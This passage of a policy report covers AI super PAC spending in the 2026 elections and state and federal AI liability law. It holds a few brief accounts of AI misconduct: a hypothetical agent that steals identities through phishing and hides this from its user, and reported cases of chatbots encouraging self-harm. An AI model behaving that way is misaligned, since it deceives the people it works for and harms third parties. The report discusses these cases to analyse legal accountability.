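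Leading the Future usually avoided the subject of AI in its ads. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) traces this approach to the cryptocurrency industry, which had won races in 2024 by advertising on whatever voters already cared about. According to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025), Leading the Future's first spot for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, called him a "Trump conservative", and its closest reference to AI was a phrase about American technology investment.

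The first advertisement against Bores attacked the RAISE Act directly. Dayen quotes its charge that the bill "hands AI to state regulators" and would "crush innovation, cost New York jobs, and fail to keep people safe". It was about regulation and jobs, and the quoted passages do not mention lawsuits. That fits the bill, which gave nobody a new right to sue. (A separate New York bill on developers' liability had drawn much less attention.)

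Bores was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler. Think Big spent $8.3 million opposing him, according to a CNBC analysis of filings summarized in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Jobs and Democracy, a committee backed by Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* gives $19.26 million for all the pro-Bores committees with ties to Anthropic. The Intercept counted $21.3 million in spending by the two main networks, for and against Bores combined. The totals differ partly because journalists counted different committees, but by CNBC's and AInauten's figures, Bores's allies outspent Leading the Future by roughly two to one.

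He lost anyway on June 23, 2026, with 35 percent of the vote to the winner's 39 percent. The winner, Micah Lasher, was also a state assemblymember and had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so New York Democrats had not rejected AI regulation. For that reason, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) did not treat the result as a simple win for the super PAC. Voters also had many other reasons for their choices, in a race with other well-known candidates such as Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy.

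Much of the coverage treated the primary as a contest between companies. The Associated Press did so before the vote in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026). *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) called the result a draw and noted that Bores had become more popular after the super PAC targeted him. Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies had got very little for their money across 35 elections. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", but later told The Intercept that the spending had helped to "elevate the issue of AI".

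The attack may have helped an obscure state legislator by bringing him a national reputation and millions of dollars in support, but it may also have caused his four-point loss. Without polling that isolates the advertising's impact, nobody can tell which effect was larger.

### Anthropic's money and OpenAI's distance

Leading the Future's main rival was Public First. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded the network to support candidates who favor AI regulation. Anthropic pledged $20 million to it in February 2026. By the summer, Public First Action, part of the network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million. Including his gift, Anthropic's staff donated more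 than $3.1 million, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*.

Public First's supporters can fairly say that its candidates favored rules that would bind Anthropic too. But Anthropic pays for half of the political network, which gives it some say over which regulation the network counts as good. Anthropic had lobbied over the details of SB 53 and accepted an Illinois law without the release ban that safety advocates first proposed.

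OpenAI's position was less clear. The donations to Leading the Future came from Brockman personally, and in May 2026, the week it disavowed the Illinois liability shield, the company issued statements distancing itself from the super PAC. Transformer reported the statements and, in the same issue, that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had co-hosted a fundraiser for Senator Jon Ossoff with Ron Conway, one of the super PAC's backers. The fundraiser does not contradict the statements, since it was for Ossoff and not the super PAC, but it shows that the company had not broken with all of the group's donors.

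The statements did not end the campaign against Bores, who lost six weeks later. They may have reflected disagreement inside OpenAI. Its employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that explicitly opposes Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president, Brockman, funds. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites a New York Times report that Brockman backed out in September of giving Leading the Future's network another $25 million.

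### The November results

After the election, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Public First had spent more than $63 million, by the group's own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. CNBC's totals from election filings are lower because they stop on October 20 and cover only independent expenditures, the money that groups spend directly to support or oppose candidates. Groups can also give money to other committees. Public First, for example, transferred $3 million to one supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53.

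| | Leading the Future | Public First and allied groups |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expenditures in primaries | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| Independent expenditures in general elections, to October 20 | About $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Post-election total | At least $54 million | Over $63 million (Public First only) |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 (Public First only) |

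Neither network was the biggest spender in technology. The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk more than $445 million.

Leading the Future's better win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats. The Intercept calculated that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general elections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). It also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks federal disclosure rules. If so, the filings do not fully show where the money went.

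The network did badly in close races. American Mission and a related committee spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Two Republican House candidates the network backed, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost. In Florida, Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat on whom Leading the Future had spent $310,000 in the primaries, kept his seat. Public First's side had supported his Republican opponent with nearly $857,000.

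Wiener won a House seat in San Francisco, and Manny Rutinel won one in Colorado. Rutinel was an architect of Colorado's AI law and had made his record on AI regulation central to his campaign. Public First helped both candidates. In North Carolina, a Public First committee had spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee survive a primary challenge from her left.

Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). He had an interest in saying so, and several Republicans his own side supported also lost. Democrats won across the country that night, including in places where AI was not the main issue, so party explains many of these results better than either network's spending. Rutinel's victory is better evidence that a record of regulating AI did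 not hurt a candidate in a competitive district.

Leading the Future may have hoped to influence legislators who never faced its advertising. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told *WIRED* that the group wanted to intimidate them into not regulating AI. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who also wants stricter rules, said in July that consultants were advising candidates to avoid the subject so that no AI super PAC would spend millions against them.

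Such caution is hard to measure, but Illinois legislators showed little sign of it. Leading the Future had spent more than $1 million there to help Melissa Bean win a Democratic congressional primary in March 2026. In late May, while Think Big was still campaigning against Bores in New York, the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, which included the yearly audit that New York's legislators had given up.

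## Bills that would make AI developers easier to sue

While OpenAI was asking Illinois for a liability shield, some legislators there and in other states were trying to make AI companies easier to sue. The strictest bills would have made developers liable for some injuries no matter how careful they had been, and none of those has become law. Colorado and California passed milder measures, which mostly still make liability depend on fault.

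### Liability without negligence in Rhode Island and New York

In January 2025, Representative Lauren Carson introduced H 5224, a Rhode Island bill based on Gabriel Weil's academic case for strict liability. Senator Victoria Gu, who chaired the state Senate's new committee on AI, sponsored the Senate version, S 358. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) writes that he helped design it.

The text, Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), covers models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, along with some modified versions of them. A developer would have to pay for an injury, "regardless of the degree of care" it took, if four things were true:

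- The injured person was not a user of the model.
- The model's conduct caused the injury.
- The same conduct by a sane adult would have been negligence, an intentional tort (a deliberate wrong such as fraud) or a crime.
- Neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal strangers' identities, and it hides this from the user. The user is innocent, so the victims can sue only the developer, and under current law they must identify a precaution that would have stopped the agent, which may not exist. Under the bill, they would only have to show that a person who did the same would be liable and that nobody using or modifying the model could have foreseen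 the agent's conduct.

The developer might still have had a defense in this case, because the bill covers only injuries that would count as harm in a negligence suit, and purely financial losses rarely do.

Fraud also requires intent, and many people doubt that software can intend anything. The bill would have required courts to presume that a model had the same state of mind as a person acting the same way. The developer could have overcome this presumption only by persuading the jury that it was wrong, and could not have argued that machines have no minds. These rules made the presumption much stronger than the one California briefly considered in SB 813.

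A developer would escape strict liability by proving, as an affirmative defense, either that its model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job or that the model had merely failed to perform as well as the user hoped. If a hospital's model missed a tumor, for instance, the patient could recover under the bill only if a radiologist would have been careless to miss it.

### Weil's reasoning

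Weil (2025), in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224*, predicted that courts would judge carelessness by AI developers as narrowly as they judge carelessness by drivers. When a driver runs over a pedestrian, courts ask whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether his trip was worth the danger to other people or whether he should have bought a lighter car. In AI cases, Weil expected courts to ask only whether the developer had skipped some well-established safety practice. If the established practices cannot make powerful models safe, a developer could follow all of them, release a dangerous model and owe nothing.

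This depends on his prediction about the courts, and Ramakrishnan takes a broader view of negligence. No court has settled the point for frontier models.

Weil thinks product liability would not fill the gap, partly because it works much like negligence in practice. The part closest to true strict liability covers manufacturing defects, where a unit differs from its design. These rarely occur in software because copies are nearly perfect.

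The bill protected only non-users because they have the least power over developers. A dissatisfied customer can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, but a stranger whose identity an AI agent steals has had no dealings with the company. Weil also argues that liability works well where experts disagree, because a court can wait for an actual injury, while a regulator has to estimate the danger in advance. Waiting works badly for a disaster so large that no developer could pay for it. His wider proposal, the subject of AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), would therefore let people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters, an idea the Rhode Island bill left out.

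Weil's bill would not have helped the woman in the poisoned-water example, because the man who used the chatbot intended the harm. It overlaps most with Illinois SB 3444 in the case of an agent that does $2 billion of damage on its own. Under Weil's bill, the victims would not have had to prove negligence, let alone recklessness, if nobody could have anticipated what the agent did.

### The industry's answer, and a second bill

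TechNet (2025) objected that the bill treated models above a certain size as dangerous regardless of how they were used, and exposed developers to liability for uses they might be far removed from. The House committee held H 5224 for further study on the date given on Weil's testimony (FastDemocracy, *HB 5224*, 2025), and the Senate committee did the same with its bill on March 18 (FastDemocracy, *SB 358*, 2025). Rhode Island committees routinely do this after a first hearing, and many bills go no further.

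Carson tried again in February 2026 with H 8052. The new text, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), dropped the size threshold, so it applied to anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model. It covered injured users as well as non-users. But it made the two defenses "absolute", so they would defeat every kind of claim, including common-law claims.

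That change could have left some victims worse off than they are now. Suppose a self-driving van hits a cyclist whom a careful human driver might also have hit, and the van's developer had ignored a cheap fix that would have let it stop in time. Today she can sue for negligence over the missing fix. Under H 8052 the developer could have defeated her claim by proving that the van drove as well as a careful person. In that respect the bill protected developers more than SB 3444 did, since it applied to a single injury and had no exception for recklessness. This may have been a concession or just bad drafting. (The defenses refer to a "covered model", a term the 2026 bill no longer defines.)

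Opponents seem to have overlooked that the bill's defenses would block negligence claims. TechNet (2026) called the defenses narrow and unworkable but did not mention this effect. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) described the bill as covering harm to non-users, which was true only of the earlier version.

Some of TechNet's other objections are stronger. Without the size threshold, a researcher who gives away a small model could owe damages for an injury caused by someone else's version of it, if that person was not at fault. There is also no obvious human standard of care for a system that writes code, gives medical advice and plans holidays. But TechNet was wrong that liability without fault "removes the incentive" to invest in safety, because a developer that must pay for every injury saves money by preventing injuries, unless it is too poor to pay.

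TechNet also objected to the presumption about mental states, arguing that AI systems have no intent and only generate outputs from statistical patterns. The bill does not require AI systems to have intent, because it compares a model's conduct with a person's to decide who pays. Weil had already answered a different complaint, that varying state laws would burden developers. He argued that strict liability requires no paperwork or particular test, so developers have the same task in every state, to prevent harm. His conclusion that this avoids a patchwork entirely is too strong, since even the two Rhode Island bills differ on who may sue and which defenses apply.

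BillTrack50 lists H 8052 as held for further study on March 26, 2026. TechNet's letter is dated six days later, so it cannot have led to that decision.

On June 9, 2025, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which contained nearly the same rule as that year's Rhode Island bill. The legislature passed his RAISE Act three days later. Bores was the only sponsor of the Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act, which went back to the Assembly's science and technology committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). Leading the Future's first advertisement against him attacked the RAISE Act, although the other bill was a much greater threat to developers.

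### AI as a product in Illinois

In February 2026, Illinois Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz introduced House Bill 5044, the *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which would define chatbots as products by statute. A provider would be liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. A winning plaintiff could also recover attorney's fees, which would make small claims worth bringing.

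HB 5044 and Weil's 2025 bill both rest on strict liability, but they protect almost opposite groups of people.

| Case | Strict liability under Rhode Island H 5224? | Strict liability under Illinois HB 5044? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent told to start a business steals strangers' identities | Yes, if their losses count as harm | No, the victims are not users |
| A chatbot encourages its user to kill himself | No, the victim is a user | Yes, if the chatbot caused the death |
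| A man poisons a town's water with a chatbot's help | No, the user intended it | No, the victims are not users |

The bill came from a model chatbot law written by the privacy advocacy group EPIC (2026). The group urged Illinois to adopt the model's liability section as a step toward justice for people who had suffered severe harm. Ashley Hokenson, deputy for policy in the state attorney general's office, agreed, telling legislators that companies must answer for "the design and marketing of their products", according to Beecher Local's *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire* (2026).

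The trade groups replied that AI is nothing like a product. NetChoice (2026) argued that a brake pad stays the same after it leaves the factory, while a chatbot's answers change with each update and each user's questions, so nobody can predict every way it might fail. Aden Hizkias of the Chamber of Progress made a similar point in a letter quoted in Axios' *Illinois lawmakers debate new AI guardrails* (2026). This is a reason to doubt that a maker could prevent every injury, but the usual justification for strict liability is that the company should bear the cost even of injuries it could not prevent.

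NetChoice's objections to the drafting were stronger. HB 5044 does not define "injury" or specify what happens if a user ignores warnings, and its definition of a chatbot might cover spoken directions from a GPS. Courts might apply the usual limits of product liability law, including the need for a defect, but they could also read the sentence making providers liable for "any injury" as having no such limits.

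The Senate had two longer bills with the same operative wording, SB 3502 from Senator Rachel Ventura and SB 3590 from Senator Mary Edly-Allen. Under SB 3502, listed as the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), a plaintiff has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability does not require that proof, but the defense lawyer Warnick (2026), in *Illinois Widens Reach of Product Liability for a New Generation of Products*, presents both bills alongside HB 5044 as part of a move toward strict liability.

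The bill's literal wording is harsher on plaintiffs than that. It joins three kinds of carelessness (in design, in warnings and in a promise about the product) with "and", so a plaintiff would have to prove all three. In a case about a bad design, she would also have to prove that the developer *had* accounted for foreseeable misuse, which would normally help the defendant. The drafters surely meant to write "or" in the list and "failed to account" in the misuse clause. A separate section preserves existing claims unless they directly conflict with the bill, so plaintiffs could probably have avoided these mistakes by bringing those claims instead.

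SB 3502 and its twin, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), would still have helped some people. They define harm to include financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, so a customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent, who has no negligence claim today, might have had one. Companies would also have had a reason to be careful, because courts would presume that a product was not defective if the company had tested it, disclosed its risks and met several other conditions. Warnick describes this backwards, as a presumption of *defect* against companies that did not test.

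None of these bills is known to have passed. Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026) shows that the House bill returned to the Rules Committee on March 27, more than a month before the hearing at which EPIC and NetChoice argued over it. SB 3502 gained two cosponsors in April, according to FastDemocracy's *AI Product Liability Act* (2026). Warnick reports that both Senate bills stayed active until a deadline for a final Senate vote, and he described them as still pending when he wrote.

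NetChoice told Illinois legislators that the right question is whether a provider "acted negligently or fraudulently", and TechNet asked Rhode Island for a negligence standard in a letter dated eight days before the hearing on SB 3444. OpenAI sought a shield from negligence claims, which was more protection than these two leading technology trade groups were defending elsewhere that season.

### The First Amendment objection

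At the April 9 hearing, Cutinello reports, Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association argued that liability for the ideas AI produces "would undoubtedly violate the First Amendment" because it would restrict the public's right to receive information. This is close to Ramakrishnan's point that developers who fear liability will have their models refuse useful questions. In April NetChoice (2026) similarly warned that a Minnesota chatbot bill would lead companies to over-censor or withdraw useful tools.

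Courts have taken this seriously for books. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who sued the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after they relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability law does not cover the ideas in a book and that publishers have no duty to check a book's accuracy.

The best reply is that plaintiffs can sue over how a company built a chatbot without suing over the ideas it expresses. The Florida judge in the Character.AI case made this distinction in 2025, when she let the product claim proceed only so far as it arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions in it. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Leaving out an age check and building a system that keeps a suicidal teenager talking are both design choices. Hokenson's phrase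 about design and marketing fits this theory better than HB 5044 does, because the bill covers any injury from a chatbot's use, including one caused by a false statement.

"Undoubtedly" was therefore too strong, but the objection had some merit. Supporters of such laws recognize this, and in March 2026 EPIC (2026) proposed changes to a Maryland chatbot bill partly to make it less vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. The objection has little force against Weil's bills, which excluded defamation and were aimed mainly at what agents do, such as sending phishing emails, which nobody has a constitutional right to receive.

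### Colorado divides the blame

Colorado's dispute was about companies that buy AI from others. The state's 2024 act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Only the attorney general could enforce it. Businesses called the act unworkable, and Governor Jared Polis convened a special session in August 2025, where legislators considered changes before the law was due to take effect.

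Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the act, proposed to simplify its duties and make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable when a deployer's use of a system broke the law. Under that rule, a victim can collect the full amount from either company, which must then recover the other's share. Developers would not have been liable if a customer misused the system in a way the developer had forbidden and could not have foreseen. Consumer advocates wanted developers to share the cost, while technology companies objected to paying for their customers' decisions. A tentative deal fell apart, and legislators instead postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026.

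The two sides eventually compromised. A bipartisan committee recommended a new approach, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The legislature passed SB 26-189 on May 9, 2026, and Polis signed it five days later. Its passage followed two years and three sessions of attempts, according to Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Rodriguez said that with the 2024 act he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

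Colorado's new law drops impact assessments and risk-management programs and mainly requires companies to tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them. It creates no new right to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, but it sets rules for discrimination suits that people can already bring under other state laws. The main rules, as described in Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, are that each company is liable for its own share of the fault and that a developer is not liable if the deployer used its system for something other than its intended purpose.

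Suppose a landlord's screening software illegally rejects a tenant, who sues and wins $100,000. If the jury assigns 70 percent of the fault to the developer and the rest to the landlord, the developer owes $70,000 and the landlord owes $30,000. If the landlord is bankrupt, the tenant loses that $30,000, which she could have collected from the developer under joint and several liability. If the landlord had instead used the software to choose employees, which was not its intended purpose, a rejected job applicant could recover nothing from the developer.

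The law also protects deployers from some contract terms. Software contracts often make the customer pay if someone sues the vendor, and the law voids such clauses where they cover a company's own discriminatory acts. In the example, the developer could not use its contract to pass its $70,000 share to the landlord. For a small business with little bargaining power, this protection may be worth more than the right to argue about how fault is divided. Holland & Knight (2026) advises businesses to review their AI contracts immediately.

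Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes Colorado's change as a move from joint and several liability to comparative fault. That description fits the failed 2025 proposal better than the 2024 act, which private plaintiffs could not enforce. The final law is better for developers than Rodriguez's proposal, but plaintiffs can still hold them liable for their share of the fault.

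Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must also give the company 60 days to fix it before suing. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

### California's chatbot laws for children

California went furthest in giving injured people the right to sue, though only over companion chatbots, which can keep up something like a human relationship. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, SB 243, in October 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. When operators know a user is a child, they must also remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and take reasonable measures against sexual content.

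Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The minimum would matter little to parents whose child has died, because their actual losses are far larger. It would help people with smaller, hard-to-value injuries, who might otherwise struggle to find a lawyer.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or causing other harms listed in the bill. Families could have sought punitive as well as actual damages. Newsom feared that restrictions this broad would amount to banning the products for minors. His concern was reasonable, because almost any general chatbot is capable of an occasional terrible answer, and even a careful company could not have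 been sure of complying.

Adam's Law (SB 1119) combined the two efforts. Bauer-Kahan wrote it with Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It requires age checks, parental controls, crisis support and limits on advertising to children. Companies are liable if they fail to take "reasonable measures" against outputs such as self-harm content, romantic roleplay, excessive flattery and emotional manipulation, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026). Liability therefore now depends on how careful the company was rather than on what its chatbot could do, a change similar to the one made to SB 1047 in 2024.

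It is less clear who can enforce that liability. Neither Forlini's article nor OpenAI's letter to Newsom specifies whether families can sue under the act or only the state can. Neither suggests that the act took away the right to sue under SB 243 or the ordinary claims for negligence and defective products. Even if only the state can enforce the new duties, a family suing for negligence might use a breach of them as evidence of carelessness, as with other California safety laws. The list of forbidden outputs could help such a family a good deal, because there is no settled custom a jury could use to judge how much flattery from a chatbot is too much.

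OpenAI negotiated over the bill before supporting it, as did Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic won the clearest concession, an exemption from the bill's requirements because it does not allow users under 18. OpenAI's gains have to be inferred from its letter, in which OpenAI (2026) praised the bill for keeping AI available to teenagers, allowing "responsible uses of memory" and recognizing that AI is not social media. OpenAI had argued the last point in the talks, noting that ChatGPT has no endless scroll.

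Memory is commercially valuable because a chatbot that remembers its user is harder to leave. It also attracts regulation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act*, a companion chatbot bill that passed the state Senate, includes remembering past conversations in its definition of a companion. But OpenAI may not have had to fight for any of these points. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 to keep AI available to teenagers, and Forlini's source on the negotiations could not disclose which issues were most contentious.

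OpenAI's letter lists seven provisions the company supports, including independent audits, but not liability. OpenAI also left out the section on lawsuits in its testimony for SB 3444, though the section it omitted this time would make the company easier to sue. In the letter, OpenAI also supports a duty to address risks before "making a product available" to young people, while its lawyers deny in court that ChatGPT is a product. Using the word in its everyday sense concedes nothing legally, but a plaintiff's lawyer may quote it.

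### How lawsuits shaped the debates

Legislators cited the families' cases when discussing their bills. Padilla mentioned the death of Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old in the Character.AI case, when he introduced his first chatbot bill, and sponsors in New York and Connecticut referred to it too, according to Discourse Magazine. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. In Illinois, Senator Sue Rezin mentioned families who had settled with AI companies when she presented her liability bill.

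These cases help explain why the laws that passed protect chatbot users, especially children. A grieving parent can tell a committee exactly what a chatbot wrote. Weil's bills addressed injuries to third parties from AI agents that nobody had misused, and in early 2025 he had to illustrate them with a hypothetical phishing scheme. The bills probably failed for legal as well as political reasons, since strict liability is a larger change to the law than a duty to take reasonable measures.

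The suits also gave the industry an argument that a new statute may be unnecessary. NetChoice told Illinois that families can already sue for negligence. It also opposed the Illinois companion bill's clause preserving product liability claims, saying the clause would expose companies to unlimited liability. But a clause that preserves existing claims cannot create that exposure, so any such risk would come from current law. Settlements spare families a trial but leave the disputed questions open, including whether a chatbot is a product.

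On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, a real case close to Weil's hypothetical one. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit came too late to influence any of the bills described here, but legislators can consider it in 2027.

Weil's 2025 rule would have fitted the case badly. Although Hugging Face had no part in the test and a person who broke into its systems would have committed a crime, the rule applies only if the user could not reasonably have anticipated the conduct, and OpenAI was both the developer of the agents and their user. If California is right that the attack was foreseeable, Hugging Face would have had to prove negligence, and OpenAI could have avoided strict liability by admitting that it should have foreseen the attack.

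## Federal preemption and state liability law

Each bill described so far would have changed the law of one state. Congress could limit developers' liability in all fifty at once through preemption, the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. A federal act can preempt only state AI statutes, such as Illinois SB 315, or it can also preempt the common law of negligence. Many federal acts include a savings clause, which lists the kinds of state law that survive.

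### How preemption reaches a lawsuit

Small differences in the wording of a federal statute can determine whether an injured person may sue under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter had burst in a patient's artery. Federal law barred states from adding any "requirement" for such medical devices, and the patient lost because the Supreme Court held that a duty under negligence law is a requirement. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a boat propeller had killed a woman, and the federal act barred a state "law or regulation" on boat safety. The Court let her husband sue because it read that phrase as covering statutes and rules but not the common law, partly because the act had a savings clause that preserved common-law liability.

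A savings clause in a federal statute doesn't always protect state claims from preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a missing airbag even though the federal act preserved common-law liability. Regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and a verdict for the plaintiff would have taken that choice away.

Suppose the woman from the poisoned-water example sues the developer in Illinois for negligence because it skipped a test for chemical weapons that any careful company would have run. Congress could have passed any of three rules.

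| Federal wording | Her negligence suit |
|---|---|
| No state may enforce a statute that specifically regulates AI development | Goes ahead |
| No state may impose any requirement or civil liability on AI developers | Dismissed |
| The second wording, plus a clause preserving common-law claims for damages | Goes ahead, unless it conflicts with a federal rule |

Even under the first wording, she would lose some of her evidence. Illinois could no longer make the developer follow its own published safety framework or hire an auditor, so she could not argue that breaking the state's AI law showed carelessness. Under the third wording, the developer would look for a conflict like the one in *Geier*. For example, if a federal agency had deliberately left the choice of tests to developers, the developer could argue that a jury may not hold it liable for choosing badly.

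### The 2025 moratorium

The first major attempt at federal preemption was a moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) describes two versions. The House version would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years, while the Senate Commerce Committee's version would have withheld federal broadband money from states that regulated AI.

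The moratorium applied to state laws "regulating" AI models and systems, with a list of exceptions. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned Senate Commerce Committee paper opposing the moratorium, reproduces a version that expressly mentions civil liability. That version spared only laws that imposed no "substantive design, performance, data-handling, documentation, civil liability, taxation, fee, or other requirement" on AI. A generally applicable law could impose such a requirement if it treated AI "in the same manner" as other systems with "comparable functions".

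The paper argues that this exception was worthless because AI mostly replaces people, not comparable software. This is slightly overstated, because a court could have found that negligence law treats all products alike. But the developer in the poisoning case could have compared its chatbot to a search engine, which Section 230 largely protects from such suits, and demanded equal treatment. The drafters had also joined the exceptions with "and", so a literal reading required a state law to meet all of them. Negligence law could not, because one condition was that the law's main purpose was to help AI spread.

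*Sprietsma* would have helped plaintiffs, because the moratorium also used the phrase "law or regulation". However, the moratorium's reference to civil liability suggests that its drafters expected it to cover lawsuits. It could therefore have protected developers far more than SB 3444 did, covering injuries of any size with no exception for recklessness.

The AI moratorium was also unusually broad. The Institute for Law & AI compares it with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which preempted state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services". An airline law as broad as the AI moratorium would have covered every state law regulating airplanes.

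Negotiators shortened the proposed moratorium from ten years to five, but the Senate removed it from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, attributes opposition to the moratorium partly to how its sponsors had shaped it to fit budget rules. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, promised to bring the idea back. Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to that year's defense bill but dropped the plan in December.

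### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would give AI developers federal immunity from civil suits over errors their models make when used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card (a document on how the model works and where it fails) and the model's design specifications. A developer would lose the immunity for reckless or willful misconduct.

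If a doctor relies on a model that overlooks a dangerous drug interaction, the patient could sue the doctor for negligence but not the developer. As in SB 3444, developers would get immunity from negligence claims in exchange for documents, but here the immunity would cover everyday injuries instead of catastrophes. It wouldn't apply in the poisoning case, because the poisoner was not a professional serving a client.

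There is a reasonable case for the bill, since a doctor can check a model's advice and is often best placed to catch a mistake. That supports dividing the fault between doctor and developer, as Colorado now does in discrimination suits, but it doesn't justify excusing a developer whose model makes errors that a careful doctor would miss. No committee is known to have voted on the bill, which expires with the current Congress in January 2027. Lummis is leaving the Senate, so someone else would have to reintroduce it.

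### The executive order and the White House framework

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". A president can't repeal state law, so the order relies on federal lawsuits and withheld funds, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* explains. The order targets AI regulation and gives developers no defense to a negligence suit.

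The order had led to no court ruling on preemption by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 act, but the state replaced the act before a judge could rule. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt acts like Colorado's where they conflict with it. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

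The White House published a legislative framework on March 20, 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It would preempt state regulation of AI development but leave states in charge of consumer protection, fraud, child safety, zoning and their own use of AI, according to *Federal AI Preemption Sounds Simple But the Exceptions Won't Be*.

The framework's most important recommendation on liability is that states should not be able to penalize developers when somebody else breaks the law with their models. The poisoning case fits that description, but whether the woman could still sue would depend on what Congress meant by "penalize". She could if the word covered only fines, but if it also covered damages, she would lose even against a reckless developer. Congress has not enacted the framework, so the question remains open.

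### The Obernolte–Trahan bills

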